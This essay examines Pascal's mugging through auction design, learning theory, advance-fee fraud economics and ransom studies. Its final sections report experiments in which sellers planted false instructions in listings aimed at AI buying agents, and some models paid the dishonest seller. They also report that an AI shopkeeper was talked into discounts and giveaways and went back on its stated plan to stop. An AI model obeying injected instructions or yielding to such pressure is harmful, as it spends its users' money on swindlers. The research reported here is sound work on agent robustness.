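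A target facing many claimants may want to choose at random from a shortlist instead of looking for the best one. *Optimal Allocation With Ex Post Verification And Limited Penalties* (2017) studies a prize whose winner faces a limited penalty if the claim turns out to be false. When there are many applicants, the best method is to shortlist everyone who claims more than some threshold, add a fraction of those below it, and choose from the list at random. Someone who promises 3↑↑↑↑3 has no better chance than someone who just passes the threshold, so there is no reason to name enormous numbers. The method's weakness is that one person can improve their chances by applying under a hundred names.

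### One imitator with many names

Conitzer and Yokoo call a mechanism false-name-proof if nobody gains by taking part under more than one name. Many ordinary mechanisms fail this test, including some that reward honesty when everybody uses only one name.

*False-name-Proof Combinatorial Auction Mechanisms* (Yokoo, 2010) gives an example with two items for sale. One bidder values the first item at $6 and the second at $5. A rival will pay $8 for the pair and nothing for either item alone. The auction sells the items to whoever values them most, and each winner pays the smallest bid that would still have won. Bidding under one name, the first bidder wins both items and pays $8.

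The same bidder can do better by bidding $6 for the first item under one name and $5 for the second under another. The first name pays $3, the lowest bid that would still have won, because 3 + 5 matches the rival's $8. The second pays $2 for the same reason, so the bidder gets both items for $5. Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara (2002) analysed this kind of fraud in *The Effect of False-name Bids in Combinatorial Auctions* and found that no false-name-proof auction for combinations of items can always sell them to the bidders who value them most.

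Voting is worse. Under majority rule, a person with enough e-mail addresses can win any online election. Conitzer and Yokoo report that for a choice between two options, the best false-name-proof rule is, in a sense, to follow the voters if they are unanimous and otherwise toss a coin, even if the vote is a hundred to one.

A target that trusts a claimant more when others vouch for them is counting votes in this way. A witness whom the claimant invented adds no evidence, like Laplace's second witness, who only repeated the first.

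False names usually cost something, which helps a little. Conitzer and Yokoo describe an election in which each extra vote raises an option's chance of winning by one percentage point, so nobody buys a false name that costs more than a hundredth of what winning is worth to them. By the same reasoning, if the price is 5 and a false name costs 0.05, the target can let each testimonial raise the chance of payment by just under one percentage point without making false names worth buying. Testimonials should barely affect the chance of payment if false names are nearly free.

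Some rules for deposits and checks fail when an imitator can use many false names. Requiring a separate deposit for each offer still works, because the imitator loses money on every name. A fixed number of checks fails because the imitator can add names until few of them are checked. Twenty checks cover a fifth of 100 offers, but only 2% if an imitator adds 900 more names. With a fine of 20, the imitator then gains an average of 4.50 per name. The target therefore has to check a fixed share of the offers, however many arrive.

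Some targets may prefer to find out who is behind each name, and Conitzer and Yokoo describe a way to do this without identifying everyone. A person with several names can prove their identity under only one, because using the same identity twice would expose them. So for every group of names that one person could profitably have invented, it is enough to ask at least two for identification and drop any that don't provide it. In a majority election, the organisers need to question only some of the winning side.

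A target that wants to pay each person only once saves less, because it must identify everyone it pays to make sure no two names belong to the same person. It still doesn't have to identify the claimants it refuses.

An imitator can also abandon a name. In another of Conitzer and Yokoo's auctions, a bidder invents a second bidder to help push out a rival, then gets the item they wanted for nothing by never answering e-mail sent to the invented bidder. A claimant who breaks a promise can disappear just as easily and return under a new name with no record of broken promises. Any rule that trusts newcomers without evidence will therefore mostly benefit people who have returned under new names.

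Social networks offer a partial defence. False accounts can link to one another without limit, but real people rarely accept links from them, so only a few accounts connect them to the rest of the network. A mechanism can exclude every account whose links to trusted accounts all run through a few others. Conitzer and Yokoo accept that this will shut out some honest people who are poorly connected, and it would also shut out a genuine visitor from the Seventh Dimension.

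### Learning from broken promises

A target that repeatedly receives the same kinds of offer can learn which ones are honored. It can limit how much influence a promise has until similar promises have come true. Halving its credence after each failure is not enough, because the next claimant can compensate by promising more.

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) develops such a method for agents that can't work out everything their beliefs imply. The agent makes a series of decisions and sees a reward between 0 and 1 after each one. It draws on a list of hypotheses, which are programs that recommend an option in each round and give a figure for the reward it will bring, called the hypothesis's promise.

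The agent also makes its own estimate of each reward, and the theory sets two requirements. First, in the long run, the agent's estimates must not be higher on average than the rewards it gets. Second, if a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent expects, then to keep rejecting it the agent must keep testing it by following its advice, and the rewards in those tests must fall short of the promises by a total that grows without limit.

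An agent can meet both requirements by holding an auction in every round:

1. Each hypothesis has an account that starts at zero, and the agent adds a small allowance to it every round.
2. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, or everything in its account if that is less.
3. The agent follows the highest bidder's advice and uses the bid as its own estimate.
4. The winning hypothesis pays its bid and receives whatever reward the advice brings.

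The bid works like a deposit. If a hypothesis delivers what it promised, it gets its money back and can bid again at once. Otherwise it runs out of money and has to wait before bidding again.

Suppose keeping the wallet reliably brings a reward of 0.5. The first hypothesis on the list recommends this and promises 0.5. The second recommends paying the mugger and promises 1, but brings 0. In round n, the hypothesis in place i on the list receives an allowance of 1/(n × i²), an example from Oesterheld and colleagues.

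After four rounds the second hypothesis has saved 0.52. It outbids the first in round 5 and loses everything. It outbids the first hypothesis again in rounds 34 and 249 and around round 1,840, so the agent pays the mugger four times in the first 10,000 rounds.

Muggers gain little here by using false names. The allowances for the whole list, however long, add up to about 16 over those 10,000 rounds, and the agent's estimates can't exceed its actual rewards by more than that. Oesterheld and colleagues also prove that if some easily identified option always brings at least a certain reward, the agent's average reward will eventually be at least as high, which they present as a kind of immunity to schemes for extracting money. Since keeping the wallet is such an option, muggers can't hold the agent's long-run average below what refusing would bring, however many there are.

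The designer has to trade this protection against delays for honest newcomers. A truthful hypothesis in hundredth place gets an allowance 10,000 times smaller than the first, and it would have to wait about 10²¹⁷¹ rounds before it could outbid a reliable 0.5. A more generous allowance, falling with the square root of n, would cut the wait to about six million rounds, but it would raise the limit on losses from liars in the first 10,000 rounds from about 16 to about 327.

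The theory also requires rewards to have a maximum. If the maximum is 10¹⁸ happy days, scaled to 1, a wallet worth one happy day counts as 10⁻¹⁸. The first hypothesis then bids 10⁻¹⁸ for keeping the wallet. The second can outbid it with a single round's allowance and keeps doing so until about round 2.5 × 10¹⁷, so the agent hands over about 250 quadrillion wallets before it learns not to pay the mugger.

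The agent also can't learn from rewards it never sees. If it records a distant reward as zero until the reward arrives, hypotheses that make honest long-term promises go broke along with those that make false ones. Finally, every test requires a real payment. Losing a wallet is tolerable, but an agent that gives away everything it owns to test one hypothesis may not be able to test another.

### Beliefs that no trader can exploit

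Logical induction, a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them, partly inspired this theory. It treats a probability as a price. If the probability of a statement is 0.7, anyone can pay or receive 70 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the statement is true. The traders are programs that run reasonably fast and look for mistakes in the prices. A trader exploits the market if its possible winnings grow without limit while its possible losses do not.

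*Logical Induction* (2016) proves that a program can keep adjusting the prices so that no such trader ever exploits them. The proof gives each trader a budget and combines the traders into a single firm, so the program only has to set prices that this firm can't exploit. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) explains why this leads to good reasoning. The prices must eventually reflect every pattern that a fast program could find, because otherwise a trader could use the pattern to make unlimited money.

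A logical inductor's guarantee does not rule out mugging, even though a mugger also looks through a target's history for something to exploit. The guarantee covers only the inductor's probabilities. Pascal's credence of 10⁻¹⁶ might be exactly right, in which case no trader could make money by betting against it. The mugger profits because Pascal multiplies that credence by 10¹⁸, whereas a ticket in the market never pays more than $1. Oesterheld and colleagues note that adding a rule for maximising expected utility on top of these probabilities runs into trouble over what would have happened if the agent had chosen differently.

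One proposal is to look for a similar safeguard in how an agent makes decisions. When the agent meets an argument of a kind that would leave it open to exploitation if it routinely accepted them, it should spend more time computing before it acts, even if it thinks exploitation is unlikely in this case. Natural selection may have given people a similar suspicion of such arguments, which would fit Yudkowsky's guess about an instinct against exploitation.

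Extra time helps if there is a mistake to find, such as a target forgetting that others will copy the offer. But Bostrom's Pascal has already checked his arithmetic, and checking again would give him the same expected gain of 100 happy days. The agent would also need to tell dangerous habits from useful ones. A habit of believing doctors lets anyone in a white coat exploit a patient, but most patients are right to have it because they can look up a doctor's licence and record. A magician making a first offer has no licence or record to look up, even if the magic is real.

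## What happens when people and software agents face such offers?

Advance-fee fraud is the closest everyday equivalent of Pascal's mugging. A stranger promises a fortune, asks for a smaller payment first to cover a bribe or a lawyer's bill, and disappears once the target has paid. If the theory is right, a target who pays should then hear from more claimants, and other people should copy the offer. Some evidence on both effects comes from fraud, kidnapping for ransom and experiments in which software agents do the buying, although none of it involves promises as large as the mugger's.

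### Why do swindlers tell unlikely stories?

Swindlers who send these e-mails make little effort to sound believable. Herley (2012) reports in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* that 51% of the e-mails catalogued on one website give Nigeria as the source of the money, and another 34% name some other West African country. By then people associated Nigeria so closely with the fraud that Google suggested "Nigerian Scam" to anyone who typed the country's name. Swindlers who already lie about stolen millions and corrupt officials could just as easily name a country less associated with the fraud, such as Portugal.

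Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, starts from what each stage of the fraud costs. Sending the first e-mail costs almost nothing per recipient. Each person who answers then takes a lot of correspondence and sometimes phone calls, and the swindler has wasted that work if the person backs out before sending money. Let C be the cost of corresponding with someone who never pays, and G the net gain from someone who does. Corresponding with everybody in a group is profitable only if the share who will pay is greater than

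C / (G + C)

If 1% of targets will pay, a scammer profits only if each success brings in more than 99 times what a failure costs. An unlikely story helps the scammer because most people who would have backed out later never reply.

Some invented figures show how this works. Suppose a swindler can send either of two e-mails to the same list, each victim sends $1,500, and each reply takes $20 worth of work:

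| | Plausible story | Far-fetched story |
|---|---|---|
| People who reply | 1,000 | 50 |
| People who pay | 10 | 5 |
| Money collected | $15,000 | $7,500 |
| Cost of correspondence | $20,000 | $1,000 |
| Profit | −$5,000 | $6,500 |

The swindler finds half as many victims with the far-fetched story but makes money, whereas he loses money with the plausible one. With these figures G is $1,480, so he profits only if more than 20/1,500, or about 1.3%, of the people who reply end up paying. That share is 1% for the plausible story and 10% for the far-fetched one.

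Herley's evidence for the model is thin. It consists mainly of counts of where the e-mails claim to come from, without any comparison of how much money different wordings earned. Swindlers copying one another's letters could also explain the counts. Both explanations could be true, because a swindler can copy a letter that works without knowing why it works, and letters that attracted too many half-convinced people would have gone out of use.

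The model also differs from the entry model in where the imitator's costs fall. In the entry model, an imitator spends the same amount on every approach, whether or not the target shows any interest. In e-mail fraud, copying and sending the message is nearly free, and most of the cost comes from dealing with people who answer. The swindler's break-even rate is therefore the share of those people who must pay. If a million people delete the message and 50 reply, the profit depends on the 50. Someone who has resolved never to pay and deletes the e-mail therefore does nothing to discourage the next one.

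Leading a swindler on before refusing would hinder the swindler more than refusing at once, and people known as scam-baiters do this for fun. They dilute the pool of people who reply to the swindler with people who only pretend to be interested, which makes real victims harder to find.

Herley's calculations suggest that the effect could be large. In one example, a success is worth nine times the cost of a failure. The swindler can rank people by how promising they look, and the ranking puts a real prospect above a hopeless one 90% of the time. The most profitable plan depends on how many people would pay:

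| | 1 person in 10 would pay | 1 person in 100 would pay |
|---|---|---|
| Share of everyone the swindler pursues | 24.6% | 1.6% |
| Share of real prospects the swindler pursues | 81.8% | 34.0% |
| Victims as a share of everyone | 8.2% | 0.34% |

A tenfold drop in the number of prospects reduces the number of victims about 24-fold, because the swindler can no longer afford to pursue people who look only fairly promising.

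Swindlers, like the target with 1,000 to spend, can run out of money too soon. If one attempt in a thousand succeeds and each costs $20, a swindler with $10,000 has about a 60% chance of spending it all before finding a victim. Herley argues that this risk makes swindlers more cautious than a simple calculation of average profit would suggest.

An agent with a yielding rule would be an ideal victim. Almost everyone would laugh at an e-mail promising 3↑↑↑↑3 happy days, so very few people would waste the sender's time by replying. The agent would reply and then pay, because the size of the promise outweighs its doubts. Human victims are probably different. Herley describes them as gullible, which suggests they think the story is likely to be true. People who believe a story don't need an astronomical reward to think paying is worthwhile, so the success of these frauds is poor evidence that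 people multiply tiny chances by vast stakes.

The advantage of a far-fetched story also depends on correspondence being expensive. If software wrote the replies and each correspondence cost $1, the plausible story in the example would earn $14,000 and the far-fetched one $7,450. Swindlers would then do better with plausible stories and would pursue more of the people who answered.

The amount victims lose to the fraud is uncertain. Herley calls the widely circulated estimates of victims and earnings from various online attacks "little better than speculation". The evidence that swindlers return to people who have paid is also weak. Herley suggests that people who have fallen for one of these frauds may be more likely to fall for a related one, in which a stranger offers to recover their lost money, but does not measure how often this happens.

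Under the model, a swindler would benefit from knowing who has paid before. At the costs in the example, corresponding with someone is worthwhile if their chance of paying is above 1.3%. A person picked at random is probably well below that, but someone who has already paid once may be above it. A list of past victims would therefore save the swindler from having to use an unlikely story to filter people.

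### Does paying a ransom lead to more kidnappings?

Studies of ransoms can test whether paying one demand leads to more, because governments have followed different policies on paying ransoms for decades. They can't test how people judge unverified offers, since a kidnapper makes a threat instead of a promise, and the threat is usually believable because the hostage really is missing.

Brandt, George and Sandler (2016), in *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers*, studied how the number of kidnappings changed over time. They modeled kidnappings as random events whose average rate can jump at certain dates, and estimated how that rate responds when terrorists win concessions, such as a ransom or the release of prisoners. They found that terrorists' successes in negotiation encouraged between 64% and 87% more kidnappings from 2001 to 2013, depending on the group of countries,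 and between 26% and 57% more from 1978 to 2013.

They used three groups: the United States and the United Kingdom, which say they do not pay; the rest of the European Union; and ten countries with a reputation for paying. Jenkins (2018), in *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?*, a review for the RAND Corporation, gives the share of cases that ended in a concession:

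| Hostages' nationality | 1978–2000 | 2001–2013 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 23.1% | 10.7% |
| United Kingdom | 10.9% | 10.4% |
| European Union without the United Kingdom | 18.8% | 21.1% |
| Ten countries with a reputation for paying | 20.2% | 23.8% |

Countries that refuse kidnappers' demands and countries that pay differ less than their reputations suggest. Even after 2000, kidnappers won some concession in about one in ten American cases and fewer than one in four cases from the paying countries. The high American figure for the earlier period may include concessions by other governments, and may also reflect the American government's secret sale of arms to Iran in return for help in freeing hostages in Lebanon. Eight of the ten paying countries belong to the European Union, so similar results for the paying countries and the European Union are not independent confirmation.

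An earlier study, *Hostage taking* (Brandt and Sandler, 2009), similarly found that past concessions led to more new kidnappings than violent endings or deaths did.

By contrast, *To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?* (2017), by the think tank New America, found no clear link between a country's ransom policy and how many of its citizens kidnappers take. It used public records of 1,185 Western hostages taken since 2001. The four highest totals were 225 Americans, 148 Italians, 143 French citizens and 137 Britons, and the United States and Britain are the two countries that refuse to pay. Jenkins reports that a 2015 study by West Point's Combating Terrorism Center also found little sign that jihadist groups choose hostages by nationality.

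These totals are hard to interpret without knowing how many citizens of each country were within reach of kidnappers. A country could have few hostages because kidnappers avoid its citizens or because few of its citizens visit dangerous places.

The studies may also be less contradictory than they seem. Kidnappers often seize whoever is available, perhaps without knowing the person's nationality. If so, a French ransom makes it more attractive to kidnap any Westerner, including an American. A comparison between countries would then show no advantage for those that refuse to pay, even if ransoms caused many of the kidnappings. For the same reason, refusing every offer does little to protect a target if claimants can't distinguish it from targets that pay.

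This explanation does not fit everything in the 2016 study. According to Jenkins, the study estimated that refusing to pay spared the United States and the United Kingdom an 87% increase in the typical rate of kidnapping. If kidnappers ignored nationality, those two countries should not have gained so much from their own policy.

It is hard to show that the concessions caused the later kidnappings. A group strong enough to win a ransom may also be strong enough to take more hostages. Location also matters. Jenkins notes that several al-Qaeda kidnappings took place in former French North Africa, where Europeans were easier to find than Americans or Britons. Governments that pay tend to deny it, so researchers can't be sure which cases to count as concessions.

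*Captivating News in Colombia* (Aparicio and Jetter, 2020) uses a better method to isolate cause and effect, though it examines the effect of hoping for a concession, not of payment itself. It covers the FARC, a Colombian rebel group, between 2002 and 2008, when the group was holding the former presidential candidate Íngrid Betancourt. The FARC took some hostages for ransom and others for political purposes. During those years Colombians debated exchanging political hostages for imprisoned rebels. If the debate raised the rebels' hopes of an exchange, they would have valued political hostages more.

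News coverage of an exchange could rise along with kidnappings without causing them, because people may discuss an exchange more when they expect new kidnappings. To isolate the effect of coverage, Aparicio and Jetter used disasters in the ten countries where most Colombian emigrants live. When more people died in these disasters, Colombia's leading newspaper printed less about the exchange. The disasters presumably gave the rebels no other reason to change their plans, so any change in kidnappings that followed was probably due to the drop in coverage.

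By this method, one article about the exchange raised political kidnappings over the next ten days to 2.9 times their daily average, and reduced ransom kidnappings by a third. The rebels seem to have taken some political hostages in place of ransom hostages. The total number of kidnappings may have fallen, because there were 2,727 ransom kidnappings over the period studied and only 213 political ones.

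Aparicio and Jetter predict this shift with a model in which the rebels divide a fixed budget between the two kinds of kidnapping. Let π be the chance the rebels give to an exchange, and c the cost of a political kidnapping compared with a ransom kidnapping. A third number, a, lies between 0 and 1 and sets how quickly extra political hostages lose their value. The best number of political kidnappings is then

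(a × π / c)^(1/(1 − a))

If a is 1/2, doubling the perceived chance of an exchange quadruples the number of political kidnappings. The kidnappers fund these with money they would otherwise spend on kidnapping for ransom.

The exchange never took place, so the rebels were responding to the hope of a concession. This supports the idea that claimants adapt to what they think targets will give them. However, articles in favour of the exchange had much the same effect as other articles about it, and Aparicio and Jetter found no sign that new information explained the result. A claimant who was carefully estimating the chance of success should have cared about both the articles' stance and new information. Aparicio and Jetter think that news coverage was enough to draw the rebels' attention to the exchange.

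Jenkins describes a clearer case of claimants moving to targets who paid. In Argentina in the early 1970s, the government refused to negotiate with urban guerrillas, but foreign companies paid ransoms for their executives. The guerrillas switched from kidnapping officials to kidnapping executives, and their demands rose from tens of thousands of dollars to tens of millions. After holding one Coca-Cola executive for ransom, kidnappers took two more in rapid succession. The Argentine groups could collect $1 million from a single kidnapping, while the Tupamaros, a guerrilla group in neighbouring Uruguay, needed about thirty bank robberies to raise that much.

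Refusing to pay did not reliably stop kidnappers, though. Uruguay's government made no concessions, yet the Tupamaros kept kidnapping people, often for publicity and without making any demand. Like the claimants who ignore a target's reputation, they had reasons to act besides winning concessions. Italy and Colombia outlawed ransom payments for a time, with little apparent effect. Jenkins concludes that catching kidnappers and breaking up their groups does more to reduce kidnapping than any policy on concessions.

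Refusing can also seriously harm people whom kidnappers have already taken. New America found that 81% of European Union hostages, excluding Britons, came home from jihadist captivity, compared with 33% of Britons and 25% of Americans. Policy probably explains only part of this difference, because jihadist groups were especially hostile to the United States and its allies. Even so, a commitment to refuse harms identifiable people, and those it may protect never learn they were in danger.

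Kidnappings also attract imitators who have no hostage. In the 1980s, Jenkins advised Catholic Relief Services after kidnappers in Lebanon took its local director, Father Martin Jenco. Many convincing con men claimed to be in direct contact with the people holding the American hostages. Jenkins later warned Church of England officials about two of them, but the pair had already persuaded the church to make a down payment.

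These men were much closer to Pascal's mugger than the kidnappers were. They promised that a hostage would come home later in return for money now, and their story was believable because real kidnappers had made the news. Requiring a deposit from the go-betweens, or having a neutral party hold the church's money, might have stopped them. The case shows both repeat approaches and imitation, although the imitators exploited people's desperation to free a hostage, not necessarily an earlier payment.

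### Can a capable agent keep an obvious weakness?

Software agents now search for products, negotiate and pay on behalf of their users, so they can receive false offers too. Intelligence alone may not protect them. An early paper, *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (Casper, 2020), suggests that even a superintelligent system could make obviously bad decisions when someone sets out to exploit it.

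Casper calls such a weakness an Achilles heel if design or training can introduce it, it lasts, it causes failures in unusual situations, and it does little or no harm in ordinary ones. The weakness might survive because the agent performs well on its usual tasks, which may leave both the agent and its designers with no reason to look for it. A yielding rule with unbounded utility seems to fit this description, because it gives sensible advice about everyday choices, such as whether to carry an umbrella, and fails only when someone offers an enormous reward.

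Casper's closest examples to the mugging are games of chance like the St. Petersburg game. In one variant, the player starts with $2 and may stop after any toss. Suppose each head triples the winnings, while the first tail wipes them out and adds a penalty of $1 for every toss so far. After one head, the player has $6. Another toss offers an even chance of winning $18 or losing $2, which is worth $8 on average, so an agent that maximises expected value tosses again. The same comparison favours another toss every time, so the agent never chooses to stop and loses money when the first tail appears.

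Casper's argument is theoretical and does not show that any particular system has such a weakness. Casper also points out that an agent that learned of a flaw might remove it or build a successor without it. But an agent can't do either if it doesn't recognise the flaw, and Bostrom's Pascal thinks his calculation is correct.

### Software agents in a simulated market

In *Magentic Marketplace*, Microsoft researchers Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) tested how language-model agents respond to dishonest sellers. They built a simulated market in which some agents buy for customers and others sell for businesses. The buyers search for a restaurant or a building contractor, exchange messages with the sellers, receive proposals and pay. One version of the market has 33 customers and 99 businesses, and the other has 100 customers and 300 businesses. The researchers ran each experiment five times.

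A purchase satisfies a customer only if it includes everything the customer asked for. The customer's gain is

value × fit − price

where fit is 1 for a suitable purchase and 0 for any other. The value of a suitable purchase is twice the average price of the items. If a meal usually costs $20, a suitable one is worth $40. Buying it at the usual price gains $20, and paying that price for an unsuitable meal loses $20. At that price, an agent should buy only if it thinks the meal is more likely than not to be suitable.

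To test resistance to manipulation, the researchers let businesses put false claims in their descriptions. Some invented awards or satisfied customers, and some made alarming claims about their competitors. Others included text disguised as an instruction to the buying agent. The researchers then counted how many of three possible payments went to the dishonest business.

GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly resisted, and the dishonest business typically received fewer than one of three payments on average. The tactics had almost no effect on Sonnet 4.5, while Gemini was somewhat vulnerable to the most forceful false instructions in the restaurant market. GPT-4o and two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, did much worse. False instructions often diverted all their payments to the dishonest business, and the two small models also sent it more payments when it claimed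 awards or popularity. Newer models have since replaced all of these, so the results describe only agents from 2025.

When the offers were honest, every model showed a different weakness, a bias toward the first proposal it received. When several businesses made proposals, the agents chose the first between 60% and 100% of the time and rarely chose the third. In some conditions GPT-4o and Sonnet 4.5 always took the first. Choices were most balanced for GPT-4.1 in the contractor market, where it chose the first proposal 60% of the time and the third 13.3% of the time. Bansal and colleagues conclude that a business would gain more by answering faster than by improving what it sells.

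An imitator could exploit an agent that accepts the first adequate offer more easily than an honest business could, because a seller that does not intend to deliver anything can reply without checking stock or prices. Such an agent also never compares rival claimants, which the argument for saving money for a real claimant requires.

Sonnet 4.5 resisted false claims best but was among the most extreme in favouring the first proposal. This gives some support to Casper's general point that an agent can be hard to fool in one way and easy to exploit in another. However, favouring the first proposal is a less subtle weakness than an Achilles heel, because it also affects ordinary purchases.

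More choice did not help the agents either. When the researchers increased the number of search results from three to 100 in the larger restaurant market, the customers' total gain fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, by 44% with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting and by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses however many they saw. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them, but this did not improve its choices. The extra businesses were not frauds, but the result suggests that an imitator using many names could do harm just by crowding the list.

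Herley's model gives a further reason to worry about software agents. Differences among vulnerable people partly protect them, because a fraud that works on one often fails on another. In one of Herley's examples, dividing the same number of vulnerable people among twenty different frauds reduces the number of victims 17-fold, since each fraud has too few prospects to be worth pursuing widely. But thousands of customers may use the same language model, so a false claim that works on one copy will probably work on many others. A swindler can also practise on a copy before approaching anyone.

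The market experiments are only a limited test of the theory of Pascal's mugging. No purchase could be worth more than twice the usual price of the items, so no seller could make up for an unlikely story by promising a larger reward. When the weaker models paid dishonest sellers, they were probably believing false claims or obeying false instructions rather than multiplying a tiny chance by a vast reward. Likewise, the models that gave in to pointless threats during the surrogate-goal tests had no large stakes to justify doing so.

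The businesses in the simulation also did not learn from one another or from earlier sales. No seller could copy another's successful false claim, and a dishonest seller could not return to an agent that had already paid. The results therefore measure how often agents give in but provide no evidence about imitation or repeat targeting.

Anthropic's Project Vend (2025) came closer to testing both, because its customers were real people who could talk to one another. Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month, setting prices and answering requests. Employees talked it into giving them discount codes, and it let many others use those discounts too. It also gave some items away. The customers asked for favours rather than promising future rewards, and a single shop run by one model can't show how common the pattern is. But one person's success made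 it easier for others to get the same concession, much as the theory predicts.

When an employee questioned offering a staff discount in a shop where almost all the customers were staff, the model announced a plan to end the discounts, but within days it repeated the mistake by offering them again.
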